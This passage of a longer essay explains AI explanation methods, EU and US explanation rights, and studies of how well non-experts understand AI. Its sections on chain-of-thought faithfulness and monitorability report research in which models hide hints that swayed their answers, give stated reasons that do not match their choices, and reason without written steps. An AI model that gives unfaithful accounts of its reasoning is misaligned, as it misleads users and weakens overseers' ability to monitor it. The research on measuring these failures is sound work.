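| Score | 12 | 9 | +3 |

The division is easy here because the formula simply adds up separate terms. Many models combine their inputs in other ways. Imagine that the tool also gave 2 extra points to patients who are over 55 and have a tumour larger than 1.8 cm. The woman would score 14, and it would be unclear whether her age or her tumour had earned the extra points. SHAP, a popular method that borrows an idea from game theory, handles this by replacing the average patient's values with the woman's one at a time, in every possible order. If her tumour size goes in first, it adds 2 points, and her age then adds 3 because it triggers the bonus. If her age goes in first, it adds 1 point and her tumour size adds 4. SHAP averages over the orders and credits 3 points to size and 2 to age. (In practice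 it fills in the missing values from many patients, where this example uses a single average one.)

Users can easily misread even a correct attribution. Frailty gets a zero because the woman has the same frailty grade as the average patient, but the tool still deducts two points per grade. At grade 3 she would score 8, and the tool would advise monitoring, so she would be wrong to take the zero to mean that frailty makes no difference. Attributions also depend on which patients she is compared with. If their tumours averaged 2 cm, the size of her tumour would get a zero too.

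A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. The woman's age and frailty together contribute 4 points, so the tool advises monitoring if her tumour contributes fewer than 6, as a tumour smaller than 1.5 cm does. The explanation would be "If your tumour were smaller than 1.5 cm, the recommendation would be monitoring." Such an explanation may give a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, a starting point for contesting it.

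The woman can't shrink her tumour, but she can use the explanation to judge how close a call the recommendation was. If scans of this kind are accurate to within 2 mm, a measurement error cannot have changed the result. Two other counterfactuals are correct. The tool would have advised monitoring if she had been younger than 40, or if the surgeon had given her frailty grade 3. The formula does not define how many years of age count as equal to a centimetre of tumour, so it does not determine which of the three changes is smallest. Somebody has to choose which one to show her. She might find frailty the most interesting, because it is the only one of the three inputs that depends on the surgeon's opinion.

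To produce an example-based explanation, developers choose a measure of similarity, search the records for the patients most similar to the woman, and show her those who received the same recommendation. She might see a 58-year-old with a 2.1 cm tumour, who scored 12.2, and a 63-year-old with a 1.9 cm tumour, who scored 11.9. If the display also includes what happened to them, she learns about outcomes from only two people. A third patient, aged 60 with a 1.4 cm tumour, is nearly as similar but scored 9.6 and went into monitoring, so a display limited to patients with the same recommendation would leave this patient out. All three patients resemble the woman in the three inputs, but perhaps none of them had a husband to look after, as she does.

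### What a correct explanation leaves out

The attribution and the counterfactual both describe the formula exactly, so neither could be more faithful to it. Suppose two companies independently arrive at this formula, one by choosing weights to predict which patients would live longer after surgery, and the other by choosing weights to reproduce what surgeons had decided in earlier cases. A score of 12 from the first tool is a forecast about survival, while the same score from the second means that surgeons have tended to operate on patients like this woman, for whatever reasons they had. The attributions and counterfactuals are the same for both tools, so the woman cannot tell from them which tool she is using.

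Better explanation software would not solve this problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithm that produces such explanations as one that takes a model's decision function and the data of one case. Some methods, including SHAP, also use the distribution of the inputs across patients. These algorithms receive no information about which outcome the developers decided to predict or what later happened to any patient, so their explanations can't include it.

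Attributions leave out the tool's accuracy for the same reason. If the tool is less reliable for patients with blood results like the woman's, she won't learn that from an attribution, because attributions cover only the inputs a model uses and the formula doesn't use blood results. Haag's list of users' questions also leaves out "What exactly is this tool predicting?" and "How often is it right about people like me?"

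An explanation can still give someone a reason to look for the missing information. The woman's surgeon might be puzzled that age counts in favour of surgery, since an older patient has fewer years in which a slow tumour could harm her and may find it harder to recover from an operation. Perhaps older patients in the records had more dangerous tumours, or perhaps the hospital tended to operate only on the healthiest of them, who then did well. The surgeon would not have thought to ask without seeing the "+1" for age, but would have to go to the developers and their data for an answer.

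### What an explanation reveals about a complex model

Anyone who has the formula hardly needs explanations of single scores, because they can calculate every score. People use these explanations mostly for models that nobody can read. With such models, users who see an explanation of one output tend to draw conclusions about other cases, and these can be wrong. For example, a doctor who sees "size +2" may infer what the tool would recommend if the tumour grew. Günther and colleagues prove theorems about when such inferences are safe.

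They represent what the user already knows about the model as a class of possible models. She may know, for instance, that the tool is a decision tree. A decision tree asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tumour is larger than 1.5 cm, and gives an output at the end of each path. The depth of the tree is the number of questions on its longest path. When she sees the tool's output for her own case, she can rule out every tree that would have given a different output, which leaves a set of trees, P. When she sees the explanation, she can rule out every tree in P that doesn't fit it, which leaves a smaller set, E.

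The explanation is informative if this last step tells her something about other patients. More precisely, for any random sample of patients, there is a set of output patterns that the trees in P could produce. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that the trees in E cannot produce all of these patterns. If the trees in E can always produce all of them, the explanation is uninformative, and she has learned nothing about how the tool treats other patients beyond what the output alone told her.

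The gradient, the simplest case, measures how quickly the score changes with each input. For the kidney formula, it consists of the three weights 4, 0.1 and −2. If the woman knows that the tool computes a weighted sum plus a constant, she can work out the whole formula from these weights and her score of 12. If the formula also contained tiny ripples, each at most a hundredth of a point high, they would change hardly anyone's recommendation. But ripples can be so steep that the slope at her exact values could be any number, so a user who cannot rule them out learns nothing from the gradient. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. They become informative if the user knows that the slope has a limit and changes only gradually from one patient to the next.

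Other methods follow the same pattern. SHAP values are uninformative if the tool could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. The same is true of anchors, which are rules such as "the tool advises surgery for 95 per cent of patients over 55 with tumours larger than 1.8 cm", although a rule with no exceptions is informative even for very deep trees. An ordinary counterfactual shows only that one slightly different patient would get different advice. If the tool would advise monitoring for the woman had her tumour measured 1.4 cm, the simple formula would also advise it for every smaller tumour, but an intricate model might advise surgery again at 1.3 cm.

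Counterfactuals are informative for complex models too if they are provably the closest possible. Every patient who differs less from the woman than the counterfactual does must then also get "surgery", so she knows how stable her recommendation is. But the programs people actually use look for a nearby case by trial and error and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues prove that if a method is uninformative for one patient, adding explanations for any finite number of other patients doesn't make it informative (for anchors, this holds as long as the rules do not overlap).

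The theorems cover models that work on tables of data, such as ages and measurements, but not those that work on text or images. They generally assume that patients can have any combination of values, with no gaps. They also assume that the software calculates each explanation exactly and that everyone involved is honest, and both of these assumptions favor the explanations. However, someone counts as learning from an explanation only if it rules something out with certainty. In practice, a doctor may reasonably think that the output of a hospital's model is unlikely to fluctuate wildly between similar patients, and an explanation can then make some conclusions more probable without proving them. Günther and colleagues leave such probable inferences to future research. They accept that explanations are useful as rules of thumb, for example when developers look for bugs.

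The positive results are also weaker than they may sound, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all, which may be far too little to help with a decision. Still, a hospital can make an attribution more useful to the woman by adding information about the model's general behaviour, such as "a change of up to 3 mm in tumour size has never altered a recommendation by this tool".

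### Language models that explain themselves

Instead of using a scoring tool, the woman could describe her situation to a chatbot, which would give her a recommendation and several paragraphs of reasons, much as a doctor might. Many current models also write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they answer. These texts are easier to read than SHAP values, and they may mention her husband if she does. But they may not be faithful to the process that produced the answer.

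Researchers usually cannot see what produced a model's answer, so they introduce a known influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In the procedure Richard Young describes in *Lie to Me* (2026), the researcher first asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. The researcher then asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

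In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. The researchers also tested models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and these mentioned the hints in less than 2 per cent of cases.

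Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and found higher faithfulness rates, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with an average of 69.7. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging one, and partly to possible updates to the model. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the average to 82.6 per cent. So a faithfulness rate depends partly on how it is measured, and a user can't treat "75 per cent faithful" as a fixed property of a model. But in every version of the test, the reasoning given for many answers left out something that had changed the answer.

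How often the models acknowledged a hint depended strongly on its type. They acknowledged about 79 per cent of hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 54 per cent of those that cited an expert's opinion and 36 per cent of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. The last two types are the most like ordinary conversation. If the woman mentions that her brother-in-law, a surgeon, would operate, the chatbot may lean towards surgery and then justify it entirely by the size of her tumour.

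Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is the part most users read. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but it may be missing because a short answer leaves out most of what came before it. Either way, users who read only the answer do not see the omitted information. Some companies also do not let users read the full chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several OpenAI reasoning models that provide only a summary.

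### Predicting what the model will do

The hint test checks for only one kind of omission, so a model could pass it and still give poor explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests will also become less useful as models improve and are no longer misled by planted hints. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, then age evidently mattered, and a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned it.

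Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of its answer in one case helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from medicine and business, and used other language models as the observers. Each observer saw the first case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the percentage by which the explanations reduced the observers' errors. For example, if an observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 with them, errors fall from 30 to 21 and the score is 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

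Language models' explanations contain information about how the models decide, but between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though a reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to stay on course again.

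This way of measuring faithfulness comes close to measuring understanding, which here means the ability to use information correctly. But the observers were language models, and a worried patient may get less out of the same text. Users can also learn to predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. The woman might learn from a chatbot's explanations exactly when it will recommend surgery and still not know how patients who follow its advice fare.

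Changing the question is a more direct way to find out what influenced an answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that does this automatically. In one case, a model called Gemma explained a short computer program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers that one of the program's functions could return. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

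Karvonen and colleagues also gave AI agents three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked the agents to predict the effects of such changes. The agents did no better with the tools than with the text of the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the relevant detail and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. This suggests that experts can't rely on these tools to find a model's true reasons and report them to users.

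### Reasoning that leaves no text

A chain of thought is most likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, because the written steps must then contain much of the work. This assurance became weaker in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are in decline. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

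*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, including puzzles, programming and science questions. It estimates that Astra, without writing out its steps, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is imprecise because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, and calculating the limit required assuming that it would fail at some much longer ones. Results also varied widely between tasks, and Astra solved fewer than a third of the sudoku puzzles.

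The trend will probably continue. Pachocki (2026) and co-authors at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic training improves, and that some design changes have the same effect. Some developers are going further and building models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal numerical states. The models never turn these states into words, as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains.

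Most researchers who study how models reason without writing it down worry about models that might conceal harmful plans, but the consequence for users is more ordinary. A surgeon might take a few minutes to weigh surgery against monitoring for one patient, so a model like Astra may well be able to reach an answer before it writes any reasoning. The reasons it then gives could still be accurate, but the user can't assume that the model needed them to reach its answer. The user is like someone listening to a loan officer who sincerely gives reasons for a decision he made in the first few seconds.

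The reasons can still be useful. If the chatbot writes that tumours of 2 cm seldom spread within five years, the woman's surgeon can check the claim, which is true or false regardless of what produced the recommendation. The woman can also read the reasons as an argument and accept it if its steps are sound. But she can't safely treat them as a complete record of what influenced the answer, because her brother-in-law's opinion may have affected it even if the reasons don't mention him.

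She can run a small version of Karvonen and colleagues' test herself by starting a new conversation, leaving out her brother-in-law and seeing whether the recommendation changes. She should try each version several times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently from one time to the next. She can use the same method to test the goal behind the advice, which nobody may ever have specified for a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot claims to have put her wish to look after her husband first, she can tell it in another conversation that she cares only about survival. If it gives the same recommendation for the same reasons, her priorities probably had little effect on it.

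## What the law counts as an adequate explanation

Several laws require organisations to explain their AI systems, or at least to disclose that they use them. The laws differ in who receives the information, what that person is supposed to do with it, and whether anybody must check that the person understood it. The rules that EU judges have interpreted in most detail protect affected persons, and a dispute over a cheap phone contract shows how they work.

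### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated CK as not creditworthy. CK complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles people who face such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

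Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information, although the company had told her nothing new.

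CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the information was true.

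The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "If you had lived at your address for two more years, you would have passed."

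The CJEU based this standard on the purpose of the information. Article 22 gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. If the favourable picture that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from its actual assessment, the company had to explain the difference too.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this objection must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, points out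 that consumers still cannot demand the weightings directly.

With the expert's list, CK or someone helping her could recalculate the score and catch the company in a false statement. A short counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested is much easier to understand, but CK could not tell whether it was true. This matters here because the Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account did not fit the facts. A data protection authority can obtain the details and compare them with what the company told her, but only if it takes up her complaint.

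### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the woman with the kidney tumour, because she makes the decision herself. But it may cover some decisions that a person formally makes. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The CJEU held in that case that an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't easily escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

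Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, extends further into decision support. When an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job applicant rejected by a hiring manager who used a résumé filter could use this right, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. A patient whose surgeon consulted the kidney tool probably could not, because the Act generally treats medical devices as high-risk under a separate provision, which Article 86 does not mention.

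The right to explanation in Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the amended *Article 113*, these rules start on the later date for the listed uses. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

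Loan applicants have a separate right to an explanation under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which set 20 November 2026 as the date for national rules to apply. The right applies when the credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, which is a lower threshold than the GDPR's. The lender must provide a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The applicant may also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

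Górski objects that "logic" is unclear here and could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to the complete set of formulas. Górski also thinks the GDPR is an important guide to the directive because their wording is so similar. If so, the CJEU's ruling narrows the range considerably, since it rules out a bare formula and requires enough detail for people to understand which of their data the system used.

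### Information for the people who use a system

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover a system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. These design requirements mostly concern what people can do with the information, so they come close to requiring understanding. They also protect people's freedom to reject the system's advice.

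Under Article 13, good instructions for the kidney tool would include a warning that it is less accurate for patients with unusual blood results. But as Górski notes, the two articles mainly govern what developers owe to "deployers", the organisations that operate a system. The hospital would receive the instructions, and the surgeon might receive training. Neither article would entitle the patient to anything, although she makes the decision.

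These duties also don't begin until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments by the law firm A&O Shearman. The amendments also changed organisations' duty to promote "AI literacy", which A&O Shearman describes as an "obligation of means". This means that organisations must try to teach their staff, but they don't have to show that the staff learned anything.

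American law gives developers of medical software a different reason to explain it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional and let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The kidney tool could meet the condition about images if the surgeon measures the tumour and types in the size, but not if the tool measures the tumour from the scan.

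The FDA recommended in 2022 guidance, since revised, that developers describe the software's logic and data in plain language, report the results of validation studies, and alert clinicians to missing or unexpected patient data. It also excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, partly because clinicians would have too little time to consider other information.

Under this rule, a clinician's own review can take the place of the regulator's. That is reasonable for a program that matches patients to a published treatment guideline, because the clinician can read the guideline, but less so for the kidney tool, because a surgeon can't tell from the formula whether its weights are right. She could judge the tool better from validation results, so the FDA had good reason to ask for them. However, nobody has to check that she reviews anything, and a surgeon in a busy clinic may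 not. The exemption covers only software that advises professionals, so a version for patients would not qualify, however good its explanations were.

### Duties only to say that AI is involved

Other rules require only a notice. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, by the law firm Reed Smith, it covers AI that interacts directly with people, AI-generated content, deepfakes, and systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, adds that these duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A developer whose chatbot talks to the woman about her tumour must therefore make sure she knows it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 does not require the developer to tell her what the advice aims at or how often it is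 right.

California has had a similar law for health care, known as AB 3030, since January 2025. A clinic that uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The contact details may be more useful to a patient than the notice that AI was used, because she can ask a nurse about advice that worries her even if she knows nothing about AI.

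The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it is for | Is there a check on understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Affected person | Contesting an automated decision | No, but a court can judge whether the explanation is intelligible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Learning what role the AI played and why the decision went as it did | No |
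| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Loan applicant | Responding to an assessment and seeking a review | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deploying organisation and the people who oversee the system | Using and overseeing the system | Overseers need general competence, but nobody has to test them on a particular output |
| US exemption for clinical software | Health professional | Judging a recommendation independently | The software must make review possible, but nobody has to check that it happens |
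| AI Act, Article 50 | Person who meets the AI or its output | Knowing that AI is involved | No |
| California, AB 3030 | Patient | Knowing that AI is involved and reaching a human | No |

None of these rules requires anyone to check whether a person understood the explanation they were given. There is a practical reason for this. A bank can control what its letters say, but it can't make customers read them, and few lawmakers would make every loan refusal depend on a comprehension test. An organisation can therefore comply fully with any of these rules while the person who receives the information learns nothing from it.

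### What an explanation proves about a decision

A person may understand an explanation perfectly and still find no grounds in it for challenging the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that several common explanation methods reveal very little about whether a decision was wrong. The paper judges decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 90 per cent. If an applicant's true chance, given the facts the bank uses, is 95 per cent, but the bank rejects her because its model estimates 85 per cent, the bank has made a mistake by its own standard.

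An applicant may become suspicious if an explanation conflicts with common sense. Suppose she earns €2,000 a month, and a counterfactual shows that the bank would have accepted her with €2,010. If a €10 difference should not matter, the bank's model must be wrong in one of the two cases. But it may be wrong about the imagined applicant with €2,010, in which case the bank was right to reject her. The conflict therefore shows at most that the model is wrong about somebody similar. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that anchors, which give a rule for similar cases, have the same limit.

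LIME, a method that approximates a model around one case with a simple weighted sum, supports an even weaker conclusion. If it shows that a higher income would lower the applicant's chances, and the approximation is close enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for someone like her, but perhaps by too little to change anyone's decision. All these conclusions also hold only if the applicant's common sense is correct, which it sometimes isn't. A bank may rightly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign for a loan.

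Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that give better grounds for reversing a decision. One comes from the arbitrary choices that developers make in training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but give different decisions about the same person. Suppose 100 such models assess the applicant, and 70 reject her while 30 accept her. Whatever the right decision is, at least 30 models are wrong. A bank that used one of the 100 therefore had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, unless it had a good reason to prefer the model it chose. This is a good reason to look at her application again, but it does not prove that she should get the loan.

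Incorrect data can provide a stronger case. If the applicant proves that the bank recorded her income wrongly and that the model would accept her with the right figure, the bank can defend its decision only by questioning its own model. She needs to see her data to find the error, and she needs to try other values in the model to show that the error mattered. The remaining kind of evidence is information that the model did not use. For example, a student flagged by software for cheating can produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it uses extra evidence, so a school that wants to punish only cheats should look at the drafts.

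They argue that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to such evidence, and that companies should not be able to satisfy the right to contest with standard explanations alone. This fits awkwardly with the CJEU's suggestion that a counterfactual might be transparent and intelligible enough. But the CJEU also pointed out that another part of Article 15 gives people access to their data so that they can check whether it is correct, which meant CK had more than a counterfactual to rely on.

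The proofs also leave out objections to the standards themselves. If a counterfactual showed that CK would have passed as a man, she would have a strong complaint, even if the model predicted perfectly who pays their phone bills. Explanations may therefore be more useful for exposing unacceptable criteria than inaccurate results.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view by distinguishing three purposes of explanation. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all, and experts have to show that the model is reliable and fair. Recourse helps a person get a better decision in the future. Contestability gives a person enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked, and the person has to find the error. A counterfactual such as "You would have received the loan if you earned $5,000 more"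 suits recourse, but Huang and Grote find it an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. For example, if the bank had confused the applicant with a namesake who once defaulted, a sentence about her income would not reveal the mistake.

They propose that people should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same. CK could then have asked what would happen with a different address or date of birth, without waiting for the company to choose an example. The limit matters to companies because someone with unlimited access could gradually reconstruct a secret model.

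### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks technical explanations are wrong for consumers. Developers created them to find faults in models, and Górski and colleagues found in studies that lawyers who saw such explanations were unsure what to make of them. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge, for example, has to present the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, whatever first prompted the verdict. A Polish court that consults an expert is not bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. Górski would hold a bank that uses a credit score to a similar standard.

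A justification of this kind is easier to dispute than a list of weights. If a bank writes that an applicant's rent and existing debts leave too little income to repay the loan, the applicant can answer that one of the debts is already paid, and neither needs to know how the model works. According to Górski, the Berlin data protection authority already requires a justification for decisions that involve automated processing.

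The risk is that the justification may have nothing to do with the decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' point about judges applies here, because a duty to give reasons improves a decision only if the person giving them can still change the outcome. A bank employee who must defend every score is in that position if they may depart from it, but not if they are only composing a respectable argument for a score that nobody may question. Górski suggests that language models could in principle write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because the models sometimes invent facts. That might make the texts more accurate, but it would not mean that anyone had reconsidered the decision.

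CK's case also counts against giving up on the mechanism altogether. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" sounded reasonable but did not seem to match the assessment behind the refusal. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" bars a company from offering good reasons that played no part in the result. To contest a decision, a person needs reasons they can dispute, and somebody needs to verify that those reasons are the real ones.

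### Explanation alongside review and appeal

A defender of the current laws could reply that the critics expect too much from explanations, because the laws never rely on them alone. The GDPR's introductory text lists an explanation alongside human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to challenge the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive combines an explanation with a review. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, which covers software that manages workers, likewise says that transparency is no "silver bullet" and calls for a human to check decisions or be able to review them. On this view, an explanation only has to tell people enough to decide whether to complain. A reviewer who can see the data, and if necessary the model, can then look for the error.

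This is a good reply for affected persons. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual does not establish that a decision was wrong, but a reasonable suspicion is enough to ask for a review. The review must be a real one, however, because the applicant gains nothing if the reviewer only looks at the same score and agrees with it. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families, and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so".

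The reply is much weaker for users. If the woman with the tumour misunderstands the kidney tool and chooses surgery, no authority will review her choice, and she can't appeal a decision she made herself. Her surgeon may notice the misunderstanding in time, but none of these laws requires anyone to check that she has understood the tool.

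## Whether non-experts understand what they are told

Researchers use two measures of whether people understand what they are told about AI systems. Felt understanding is how well people think they understand a system, which researchers measure by asking them to rate their agreement with a sentence such as "I understand how the model works". Tested understanding is how well people can use what they have learned, for instance to predict the system's output in a new case or say what the system is bad at.

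An informed choice depends on tested understanding. Felt understanding is much cheaper to measure, and many studies measure nothing else.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overrate their understanding of things much simpler than AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with everyday objects. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how each one worked, answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

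People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts (such as the names of capital cities) or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. The illusion probably also arises because people mistake being able to name a machine's parts for knowing how the parts work together. Feature attribution could easily lead to the same mistake, because it names the inputs that mattered but does not show how they interact.

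Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders on a crowdlending website. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Participants could also load more requests, or invent a borrower and see what the AI predicted. The model combined 100 decision trees but used only seven facts about each borrower. Forty people took part under a moderator's supervision, and 107 took part online on their own.

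The online participants first studied the AI's estimates without explanations and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. The average rose to 4.75 after they used the explanations. It hardly changed when they wrote down how the AI worked or when they took a test, but it fell to 3.64 after they saw their test results, lower than before they had seen any explanation. The supervised participants lost confidence sooner. Their average fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to put their understanding into words, and it ended at 3.73.

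The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the AI's estimate for a borrower from five ranges, and in two, they chose which of three borrowers the AI rated the most or least risky. Guessing would give an average of about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). Online participants averaged 2.66 and supervised participants 2.85, so both groups did about one question better than guessing.

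Six of the supervised participants thought aloud. They all noticed that the borrowers' details interacted, but some remembered only the striking parts. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which "does not make sense". People who formed such rules often missed that another detail, such as gender, had also mattered. They were trying to work out the model's general behaviour from explanations of single cases. Günther and colleagues' theorems show that such explanations can guarantee little about other cases.

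Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone who had seen only the estimates, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the explanations helped. People without explanations might have done no better than guessing. The test was also hard, and a lender might use the AI sensibly without being able to place a stranger's risk within a range of 20 percentage points. But the participants evidently expected to do better than they did, so their ratings were a poor guide to what they could do.

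### A defect that explanations obscured

Someone who can't predict a system's outputs may still be able to notice what it is bad at. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this with AI systems that answer questions about images and give a reason for each answer. Without telling participants, they removed the colour from half of the images before the systems processed them. Participants always saw the images in full colour. Sieker and colleagues used only questions that a system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale, so that they could attribute each mistake to the missing colour.

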